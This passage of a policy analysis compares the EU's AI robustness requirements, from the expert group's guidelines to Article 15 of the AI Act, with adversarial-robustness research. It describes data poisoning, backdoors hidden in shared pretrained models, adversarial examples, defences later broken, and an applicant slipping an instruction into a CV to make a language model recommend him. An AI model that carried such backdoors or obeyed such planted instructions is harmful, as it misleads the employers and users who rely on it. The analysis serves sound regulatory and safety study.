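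The Commission then appointed 52 people, and several observers have counted how many came from industry. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, gave one count in slides for a European Parliament seminar (Metzinger, 2019). The journalists Klöver and Fanta gave another in *No red lines*. Breton (2022), then the commissioner responsible, described the final membership in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* gives the highest count.

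| Count | Members | Industry | Academia | Civil society and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 |
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 | Not given | 10, civil society only |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* | 56 | 26 | 21 | 9 |

Klöver and Fanta reached 26 by adding lobbying associations to the 23 companies. Metzinger's three figures already add up to 52, so he must have counted those associations under another heading. The total of 56 presumably includes people who joined as replacements. By each of these counts, business had the most seats but no majority.

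These figures cover the members' employers, not their technical knowledge. The Commission's list of members, which the blog dinamic1hc copied in *europa.eu AI* (2018), gives job titles but no publications. Five titles mention machine learning or deep learning, and four of those members worked for large companies (Zalando, Nokia, SAP and BMW). About a dozen other members held research or technical posts in AI, robotics or computing. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

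The group included people who built machine-learning systems but hardly anyone whose job was to attack them. Only George Sharkov, a "Cyber Expert" from an association of small digital firms, has a job title that refers to security, and no title mentions safety. Job titles miss some expertise, since Yann Bonnet, listed as a former official of the French Digital Council, later revised the robustness questions as a member of France's cybersecurity agency. But none of the researchers whose papers the JRC cited on data poisoning and on attacks against unknown models belonged to the group.

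### The dispute over industry's influence

Metzinger was the group's sharpest internal critic. On his slides he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that the group had only four philosophers. He and Urs Bergmann of Zalando were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as scoring citizens. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry representatives pushed to delete the term, and it does not appear in the final version.

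One of Metzinger's arguments bears on robustness, though this dispute was not about it. Companies had little reason to resist robustness while it was voluntary. In a newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he pointed out that good, robust AI lets an unethical company or government behave unethically more effectively. A face recognition system that works in fog and resists tampering is also a better tool for a secret police force. This is a good reason to keep the other requirements alongside robustness, as the guidelines do.

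Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London who was outside the group, criticised its representation and expertise in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (Veale, 2020). In the article, he thanked a colleague for the term "low-level experts". He told MIT Technology Review that people considered one of the group's reports "heavily captured by industry". His article is about the policy recommendations of June 2019, not the guidelines, though largely the same people wrote both.

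Smuha, the group's coordinator, replies that the consensus rule prevented any set of members from imposing its views. Every member could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did. She adds that on the most controversial points, members often did not divide according to whom they represented. Klöver and Fanta's account supports this last point, because the two members who threatened to leave over the section on long-term risks, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, were both academics.

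However, a consensus rule that stops anyone from imposing a text also lets a determined minority keep a passage out. Metzinger describes roughly this happening to the red lines.

Breton defended the number of companies in the group. He said the group had to write policy and investment recommendations as well as guidelines, so the Commission needed firms of different types and sizes from different sectors.

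Lack of time may have harmed the robustness requirement more than the number of company seats did. The group had nine months and met nine times before it adopted the guidelines. Smuha reports that the group had planned to try the assessment list on a few real uses of AI before publishing it, but could not do so before the deadline. A trial with a hospital's image classifier, for example, might have shown early which of the list's questions would reveal a problem with a new scanner.

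### The Joint Research Centre's study

The most detailed technical advice came from inside the Commission. In January 2020, a month before the White Paper, the JRC published *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a study intended to connect the principles in the guidelines with what researchers could do at the time. It carries the usual disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's policy.

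Hamon and colleagues distinguished two signs that a model is unreliable. It may perform poorly in conditions that people would consider normal, or it may perform well but have vulnerabilities that make it fail in particular conditions. Such failures can happen on their own, or an attacker can provoke them. Hamon and colleagues therefore saw accidents and attacks as possible results of the same weakness, much as the expert group had. They did not suggest putting the two in separate paragraphs of a law.

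Their main example of an accident is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. In the last seconds before the crash, the car's software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

The paper described three typical vulnerabilities to attack: data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws". It used the last term for attacks that exploit weaknesses in the mathematics of the learning process, for instance by choosing a type of noise to which a certain model design is known to be sensitive. It also warned that keeping a model secret gives little protection, because many adversarial examples that work on an attacker's imitation of the model also work on the original.

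Developers often start from a model someone else trained, because training is expensive. Hamon and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could hide a backdoor in such a model and use it later. In a separate section on data protection, they explained that models can memorise their training data. In one case, researchers extracted credit card numbers from a model built to complete sentences.

### The limits of the defences

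The study covers four kinds of defence, and its authors were frank about the weaknesses of each.

Cleaning the training data can prevent poisoning, but in very important cases a person may have to check the data by hand. Training a model on known adversarial examples makes it more robust, but attackers adapt. Hamon and colleagues gave the example of distillation, which makes a model's outputs less sensitive to small changes. Other researchers broke this defence, someone improved it, and Hamon and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other. They added that building in security from the start is likely to reduce performance somewhat. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness but doesn't explain what a provider should do when improving one reduces the other.

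A third defence is more extensive testing, for example on photographs altered to imitate snow, fog or camera noise. The X-ray supplier could sharpen the edges and raise the contrast of its test images. Such testing covers only the changes that the testers think of.

The last defence is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. Ideally, one would prove that a program for detecting malicious software never classifies a malicious file as harmless. This is impossible in practice, because nobody has a complete list of malicious files or an exact definition of one. Researchers therefore prove something weaker about each known example *x*:

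if |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ *ε*, then the model gives *x*′ the same label as *x*

In words, no change smaller than *ε* alters the result. For a simple linear model this is easy to check. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

2 × income − 3 × debts > 0

with both amounts in suitable units, and a certain applicant scores 4. If each figure may be wrong by up to 0.5, the worst case is that income is 0.5 lower and debts 0.5 higher. The score then falls by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 to 1.5, and the bank still approves the loan. In general, an error of *ε* in both figures lowers the score by at most 5*ε*, so the decision is safe as long as *ε* is below 0.8.

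Neural networks are not linear, which makes the worst case much harder to find. According to Hamon and colleagues, the methods available in 2020 did not yet work for large networks. Even where they work, the proof covers only small changes to examples the developer already has. Such a proof would probably not help the hospital with the new scanner, whose images differ throughout from the old ones.

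### Assessing and certifying robustness

Hamon and colleagues also gave advice on how to test a model. Any metric only approximates the real task, so a model optimised for the metric may score well and do the job badly. They took the idea of external validation from medical research, where it means testing on data from a different time and place. They also warned of "spectrum bias", where the test examples are less varied than real cases. A fracture detector might find every clean break in the test set and still miss the hairline fractures that doctors need help with.

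They thought AI certification could build on the Cybersecurity Act and rest on risk assessment and extensive testing. But they did not expect it to strictly guarantee that a system would withstand attackers or do what its designers intended. A system that keeps learning can behave quite differently after a few updates, so they asked whether certificates should expire. Where no safe technical solution exists for a critical use, they wanted a human to make the final decision.

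The study ends with four recommendations. The table compares them, and two of the more specific suggestions, with what the Commission did next.

| Advice in the JRC study | White Paper, February 2020 | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments for AI, modelled on those in data protection law | Duties depend mainly on sector and use | Providers of high-risk systems manage risks (Article 9) |
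| Standard methods for assessing robustness | Promise of a "clear benchmark" | Left to harmonised standards |
| Published good practice on known vulnerabilities and their remedies | Attacks mentioned, none by name | Three vulnerabilities named, no remedies (Article 15) |
| Explainability by design | Information for users | Output that users can interpret, and instructions (Article 13) |
| Testing on data from other times and places | Not among the robustness elements | Test data must suit the place of use (Article 10) |
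| Possible expiry date for certificates | Repeated assessments for systems that learn | Certificates last up to five years |

The White Paper shows little sign of the study's influence. Its four elements on robustness come mostly from the Commission's communication of April 2019, which predates the study by nine months. The proposal follows the study more closely, but it often replaces a technical suggestion with a general duty. For example, the JRC's version would have required the X-ray supplier to test its software on images from hospitals that had not contributed to the training. Under the proposal, the supplier only had to use test data that suited the hospitals it planned to sell to, and at the time of sale those all had the old scanner.

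The limit on certificates also helped less than it seems to, because most providers of Annex III systems would check their own systems and never receive a certificate. They would have to repeat the check after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that kept learning did not count as one if the provider had planned and documented them in advance.

The Commission also sounded more confident than its scientists. In the memorandum to the proposal, it described the new requirements as already state of the art for many careful companies. Fifteen months earlier, Hamon and colleagues had written that current systems were in many respects "far from achieving the minimal requirements of safety and security" that people would expect of autonomous systems. Both statements could be true, because many high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting programs, are not autonomous in the way a driverless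 car is. But the Commission did not mention in the memorandum that the defences were unreliable.

The proposal's demand that systems simply "be resilient" is also hard to reconcile with the JRC's advice that nobody can guarantee this.

### ENISA's advice

Hamon and colleagues suggested that the Commission take ENISA's good practice guides for connected devices and smart cars as a model for AI. ENISA's survey of threats to AI, published in December 2020, covered accidents, malfunctions and outages as well as deliberate attacks, in keeping with the broad definition of cybersecurity in EU law. The Commission's drafters may have read the survey, but they put faults and attacks in separate paragraphs.

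A year later, ENISA published a second report, on securing machine-learning algorithms. It covered evasion, poisoning and the disclosure of models or data, and matched such threats with security measures. The result was close to the catalogue the JRC had asked for.

The dates limit how much either report could have influenced the Act. The first came out four months before the official proposal, when the leaked draft may already have existed. The second came out eight months after the proposal and could only have helped the Council and Parliament. Parliament added model evasion and confidentiality attacks to the list in Article 15, and ENISA's second report covers both. But these terms were already common among security researchers, and the expert group had already asked about model evasion in ALTAI.

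### Traces of the advice in the law

In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019) recalls that he and Metzinger worked together on passages for the guidelines near the end of the drafting, and that none of this work reached the final version.

Two months after the White Paper, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had ignored its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. But the Commission, on its page about the group, calls the group's work "central" to its approach and says that the seven requirements guide its legislation. On robustness, the texts mostly support the Commission, since most parts of the group's requirement appear in the 2021 proposal, though often in a weaker form.

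The JRC was well placed to advise the people who wrote the law. In *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Niklas and Dencik describe AI Watch, a monitoring unit that the JRC set up with DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. DG CONNECT had also set up the expert group and later drafted the AI Act. At least one trade association, the CECE, treated the JRC's study as a sign of the rules to come in its *European Commission’s technical report hints on the future regulatory framework of AI*.

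The best evidence that the drafters used the study is the list of attacks in Article 15. The leaked draft and the 2021 proposal name the JRC's three vulnerabilities in the same order. The expert group's lists differ, as the guidelines include model leakage and ALTAI includes model inversion. Data poisoning and adversarial examples are standard terms that the drafters could have found elsewhere, but "model flaws" is an unusual name for a kind of attack, and two texts from the same institution are unlikely to share it by coincidence.

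The drafters may have taken the list from a JRC source other than this document. Hamon and colleagues developed their study from a chapter on cybersecurity in an earlier JRC report on AI, which the drafters could have used, or someone from the JRC may have commented on a draft of the law.

This origin also explains why a flaw appears in a list of attacks. Under the heading "model flaws", the study explains that the attacker exploits the flaw. The drafters kept the heading but left out the explanation, so a provider who reads only the law cannot tell whether the term means an attack or an ordinary defect.

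The structure of the JRC report may explain why the proposal left out confidentiality attacks. The report covers the theft of training data in its part on data protection, several pages after the three vulnerabilities, so a drafter who copied the three headings from the part on reliability would have missed it.

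## How the text compares with robustness research of its time

Researchers outside the Commission had been publishing results on robustness since well before 2018. The dates of their papers show which ones the drafters of each text could have read.

### The school bus and the ostrich

Both versions of the guidelines mention one recognisable research result. In the draft, the AI HLEG warned that small changes in the data might lead a system "to confuse a school bus with an ostrich", and that someone could use this to deceive it. The group named no source, but the example almost certainly comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples".

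Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, had recognised correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. In one figure, AlexNet classified altered versions of several photographs, including one of a school bus, as an ostrich. The changes were nearly invisible, averaging less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, even some networks trained on entirely different data.

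Random changes do far less damage than deliberate ones. In an experiment with handwritten digits, 51% were still classified correctly under random noise so strong that people could hardly read them. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

A simplified classifier shows why. Suppose it takes the 3,072 numbers that make up a small colour photograph, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If each number can change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can push them all in the harmful direction, while random changes mostly cancel out:

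deliberate change in the score = 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92

typical random change in the score = √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.017

The deliberate change is about 55 times as large, although no single number has moved any further. Real networks are more complicated, but they also add up thousands of small contributions.

The expert group discussed the school bus example under methods for explaining AI decisions. This placement makes some sense, since developers who could see what a network responds to might notice that it relies on patterns no person would use. But explaining a mistake does not prevent others. The robustness requirement does not mention altered inputs in either version, so a supplier of X-ray software who read only that requirement would have learned about hackers and fallback plans but not adversarial examples.

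In the draft, the group acknowledged that it was necessary "to limit these adversarial situations" and that this was "still an open challenge" for neural networks. The 2019 version keeps the example of the bus and the ostrich and the warning about attacks, but the only open challenge it mentions is explaining what a network does. The group probably just shortened the passage, since nothing in the research of the four months between the two versions suggested that anyone had solved the problem of limiting adversarial situations.

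### Adversarial training

The most successful remedy at the time was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered images as well as ordinary ones. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a simple form of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it systematic by looking for the model parameters *θ* that solve

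min over *θ* of the average, over all training images, of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *δ* any change within a fixed limit, and *L* a measure of the model's error. For each image, the developer first searches for the allowed change that increases the error most, then adjusts the model to classify that altered image correctly. If the error is small even for the worst allowed change, no allowed change can make the model misclassify the image.

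The weak point is that nobody can be sure they have found the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and kept finding similar errors. This suggested that much worse changes were hard to find, at least for attackers using similar search methods.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs showing ten kinds of animals and vehicles. An attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trained network classified about 87% of the original photographs correctly and 46% of the altered ones. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, accuracy under attack was more than 89%.

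Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". Their optimism is understandable, because an ordinary network gets almost none of the altered photographs right. But their network still got more than half of them wrong, and this was among the best results available when the expert group began its work. A sign detector that failed that often on altered signs would not be secure in the everyday sense.

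### Why most published defences failed

Other defences proved much weaker than their inventors believed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine were supposed to work even against an attacker who knows the model completely.

Such an attacker normally uses the gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to an image increase the model's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient hard to calculate or use. This left the model's weaknesses in place, and Athalye and colleagues found them by estimating the gradient in other ways. They defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partly. Adversarial training did not rely on obstructing the gradient,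 and it kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 in their tests.

They published this in February 2018, ten months before the draft guidelines. They also pointed out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. This asymmetry matters for any legal duty to resist attacks.

Researchers responded by testing their defences more rigorously. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues' *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), almost no papers on defences in 2017 included attacks designed for the defence in question. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to get past all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which hardly helped at all. The defences' inventors had often tested them with an attack that had worked on an earlier defence,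 without adapting it properly.

This paper came out in the same month as the White Paper, which called for systems to be resilient against subtle attempts at manipulation. ALTAI, which appeared five months later, asks whether developers have carried out security tests. The paper exposes a problem with that question, since nearly all of the thirteen teams could truthfully have answered yes.

Tramèr and colleagues also argued that such tests cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack adapted to it. If they are right, testing a model against a fixed list of attacks in a harmonised standard can reveal weaknesses but cannot establish that the model is robust. A provider whose model passed the tests could still receive the presumption of conformity.

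These experiments are harder on the defender than many real situations. An applicant who wants to trick a CV-sorting program usually does not have a copy of the model, and the employer may notice if he submits a thousand slightly different applications. But he is not limited to invisible changes. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed in practice, but they are a good reason to distrust a supplier who claims to have solved the problem.

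### Fog, noise and fresh photographs

Poor lighting or a cheap camera will affect nearly all systems, including the many that will never face a skilled attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a public test for such conditions a few weeks before the final guidelines came out. The test adds 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection covering a thousand kinds of objects. Each type has five levels of severity, for a total of 75 variations.

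"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defined robustness to common corruptions as a model's average performance over them, and adversarial robustness as its performance under the worst small change. The paper also criticized many researchers for using "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. The AI Act separates faults from attacks along roughly the same line.

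For each type of damage, their main score compares a model with AlexNet:

corruption error = 100 × (the model's errors at all five levels) / (AlexNet's errors at all five levels)

ResNet-50, a newer and much more accurate network, averaged 76.7. It did best on changes in brightness (57) and worst on an effect like frosted glass (89). Most of its improvement over AlexNet came from higher accuracy in general. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much performance each network lost because of the damage, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

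A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an old model misclassifies 44% of clear images and 80% of damaged ones, while a new model misclassifies 24% and 60%. The new model makes a quarter fewer mistakes on damaged images, but both models' error rates are 36 percentage points higher on damaged images than on clear ones. A provider who declares only the accuracy on clear images, as Article 15 would probably allow, does not tell the buyer about this difference.

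Training on damaged images does not make a network robust to every kind of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. Similarly, a system whose supplier adds images from one new scanner to its training data may still perform poorly on images from the next.

Accuracy can fall even on undamaged images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired people through the same service to check the labels. They tested models from about a decade of research on the new sets.

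Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of this. The obvious suspicion was that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test images, but then the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost the least. On ImageNet the results were close to a straight line:

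new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with an old accuracy of 78.3% should therefore score 66.7% on the new images, and one such model scored 67.0%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, despite their considerable efforts to avoid this. When they used only the easiest photographs they had collected, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels.

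This is a serious problem for a law that relies on declared accuracy. The hospital in the earlier example at least knew that it had bought a new scanner, but nobody could have identified a particular change in these photographs. Recht and colleagues published their results in February 2019, so the drafters of every later text could have known that an honestly reported accuracy figure may be ten percentage points too high for new data that looks the same.

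The guidelines nevertheless probably cover distribution shift better than any other research topic, through their definition of reliability and the pilot list's question about unexpected environments.

A passage in the 2018 draft on errors in training data was less careful. The group wrote that because correct actions usually outnumber mistakes, such errors "will be diluted" in large enough data sets, though a trace of them will remain. This holds if the mistakes are independent. If each of 100 doctors has a 10% chance of misreading a certain shadow, the majority will almost certainly be right. But if all the doctors learned the same wrong rule, adding more of their readings will not dilute the error.

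### Current scores and their cost in accuracy

Defences have improved since 2017. RobustBench publicly ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. In April 2026 its leading CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, classified 73.7% of altered photographs correctly under the same limit on changes that Mądry and colleagues had used. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of objects, the leading model, from 2023, scored 42.7%.

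The ranking also supports the warning about automated tests. One model scored 75.3% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its defence reduced this to 73.1%, and it came second. The drop was only about two points, so a good standard test seems fairly reliable for well-studied types of defence.

Making a model more robust usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that accuracy on unaltered images falls as developers train a model against stronger attacks, and argues that this may be inevitable. For example, a sign detector might identify signs by their shape, which is right 95% of the time and hard to fake, or by many faint pixel patterns, which together are right 99% of the time but easy to alter. If it uses only shape, it is harder to fool but four percentage points less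 accurate.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a model's mistakes under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right but an attacker can turn into mistakes. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the 54% total is 13% ordinary error plus 41% boundary error. Zhang and colleagues used this division to design a training method that lets the developer choose how much of one kind of error to accept in return for less of the other.

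How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often attacks happen. If a share *q* of all images has been altered by an attacker, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy on unaltered images + *q* × accuracy on altered images

The table compares two robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones, assuming that an ordinary model gets every altered image wrong.

| | Unaltered images | Altered images | Share of attacks above which the robust model is better |
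|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model tested by Athalye and colleagues | 95% | 0% | |
| Robust model by Mądry and colleagues | 87% | 46% | About 15% |
| Best ordinary model tested by Recht and colleagues | 98.4% | 0% | |
| Leading model on RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% | About 6% |

The comparison is only approximate because the models have different designs. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, uses a fairer method, which includes comparing robust models with ordinary models of the same design. For CIFAR-10, it covers 98 robust models tested under the 8-step limit and 20 under a different kind of limit.

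Few systems face attacks on 6% of their inputs. If one input in a thousand is attacked, the leading robust model makes about 47 more ordinary mistakes per 1,000 images and prevents less than one mistake caused by an attack. It is then the better choice only if a mistake caused by an attack does more than about 64 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That may be true when a car misses a stop sign, but probably not when a program missorts holiday photographs.

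None of the texts explains how to make this choice. The expert group knew that requirements can conflict, and it warned in the final guidelines that making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy. It did not give the same warning about robustness, although the evidence was at least as good.

### The claim that the requirements were state of the art

In the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, the Commission described its minimum requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators". For robustness, the accuracy of that description depends on whether the requirement is to test a system carefully or to fix the weaknesses that the tests reveal.

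| Task for a careful supplier | Possible in April 2021? |
|---|---|
| Test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data | Yes |
| Test on simulated noise, blur and fog | Yes, a public test had existed since 2019 |
| Choose suitable metrics and declare the results | Yes |
| Hire specialists to attack the model | Yes, but an unsuccessful attack proves little |
| Know how accurate the software will be on an untested scanner | No |
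| Make an image classifier reliably resist altered images | No |

The first four tasks are good practice, and many careful companies may well have done them. No one could yet do the last two. In early 2021, after years of work by specialists, the best model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, still misclassified about a third of altered images. Hamon and colleagues had told the Commission the year before that efficient measures against such risks were lacking.

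Some evidence suggests that the Commission was thinking mainly of good practice. Nolte and colleagues quote the impact assessment, according to which the requirements should make "substandard operators" improve "their procedures". The claim in the memorandum would have been reasonable if Article 15 had required only procedures. But the proposal required a result, that systems "be resilient" to errors and attacks, and even the most diligent operator could not promise resilience to attacks with altered images.

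The claim does not hold even with the qualifier "many". Some careful companies surely limited the damage by keeping their models away from attackers or having people check the models' decisions, but that did not make resistance to adversarial examples the state of the art.

### What the legal wording allows for

The wording of the law is more cautious than the memorandum. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and measures against AI-specific attacks only "where appropriate". Other provisions allow for some remaining risk and refer to the generally acknowledged state of the art. These qualifications suggest that the drafters did not think perfect robustness was possible, although similar ones are common in product law.

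Putting research results into the law itself would have been a mistake. If the Commission had required in 2021 that image classifiers match the best robustness score of the time, about 66% on CIFAR-10, the figure would have been out of date by 2024. It also would not have applied to software that sorts CVs. The fact that Article 15 does not mention adversarial training therefore does not show that the drafters did not know about it. In the impact assessment, the Commission described poor generalisation and several kinds of attack quite accurately.

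The law also applies to whole systems, while most of the research concerns models, as Nolte and colleagues point out. An X-ray classifier may be easy to fool if someone can alter the images. But if the images travel from the scanner to the software over a closed hospital network, hardly anyone can alter them. The system could then be appropriately secure even with a vulnerable model, and CIFAR-10 scores don't measure the protection the network provides.

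However, the reference to the state of the art helps less than it appears to. Suppose a supplier had chosen one of the seven faulty defences in 2018. The defence had passed peer review at a leading conference, and its paper reported good results. A court might have found it hard to say that the supplier had ignored the state of the art, even though other researchers defeated the defence almost at once. The word "generally" gives some protection against this problem, because a method that has only just appeared is not yet generally acknowledged.

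A second difficulty arises when even the best method is not good enough. A supplier could argue that a model that resists three quarters of attacks is appropriate because nobody can build a better one. An authority could reply that, in that case, nobody should use such a model where attackers can reach it and a mistake could kill someone. The authority's argument seems better, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level and not merely the highest available one, but the law does not settle the matter clearly.

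All this is a good defence of Article 15, but not of the memorandum. A legal article has to be short and general, whereas an explanatory memorandum is the natural place to admit that some requirements are much harder to meet than others, which would have taken only one sentence.

### General-purpose models

Nearly all the research described so far concerns models that do one task, usually sorting images into fixed categories. The expert group understandably had the same kind of system in mind in 2018. But eleven months before the AI Act was proposed in April 2021, OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. The proposal had no rules for such models, and Article 15 assumed a system with an "intended purpose".

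That assumption makes robustness much easier to define. The supplier of the X-ray software knows which scanners its training images came from, so it can tell when a hospital's images are different. But a company that builds a CV-sorting program on another firm's language model, trained on a large part of the public internet, may not know what was in the training data, so it can't tell which CVs are unfamiliar to the model.

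Attacks on a CV are also harder to define than attacks on a photograph. For a photograph, researchers can limit the attacker to changes of 8 brightness steps and measure the result. A CV has no such scale, since an honest correction and an instruction to the model to recommend the applicant can each be one added sentence of the same length.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) briefly reviews defences for models that handle both images and text, and finds none that is satisfactory in scale, guarantees and practical protection at once. It reports that adversarial training becomes impractical for large models and gives little protection against types of attack that the developers did not train for. Methods with a mathematical guarantee need a lot of computing power, and the guarantee often does not cover every change that is too small to see.

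In the final Act, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. This restores something close to the red-teaming the Commission left out of Article 15. But Article 55 does not require any level of accuracy or robustness, so the company with the CV-sorting program must meet Article 15 for a model it did not train and may be unable to change.

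### The texts judged against the research

In the table, "understood" means the drafters described the problem and gave some sign of how hard it is. "Understated" means they mentioned the problem or covered it in general terms but did not indicate how hard it is, and "missed" means they did not mention it.

| Text | Distribution shift | Adversarial examples | Accuracy against robustness | General-purpose models |
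|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines, 2018 | Understated | Understood, but under explanation | Missed | Too early |
| Final guidelines and pilot list, 2019 | Understood | Understated | Missed | Too early |
| White Paper, 2020 | Understated | Understated | Missed | Too early |
| ALTAI, 2020 | Understated | Understated | Missed | Too early |
| 2021 proposal | Understated | Understated | Understated | Missed |
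| AI Act, 2024 | Understated | Understood | Understated | Understated |

The Act handles adversarial examples better than the proposal did because Parliament's amendment also requires providers to prepare for attacks that succeed. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues had shown why this is necessary by breaking many published defences.

The judgement on ALTAI is debatable. ALTAI correctly names the attack in a question about how exposed the system is, and a questionnaire doesn't have to review the research. But a developer who answered its questions would not have learned that most published defences had failed, and might have bought one.

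The proposal and the Act partly address the tension between accuracy and robustness, because Article 9 deals with how the requirements interact. Under the proposal, providers had to consider the combined effects of the requirements, and under the final Act they must find an appropriate balance. Neither version of the article mentions accuracy and robustness in particular, so a provider must already know that improving one may reduce the other.
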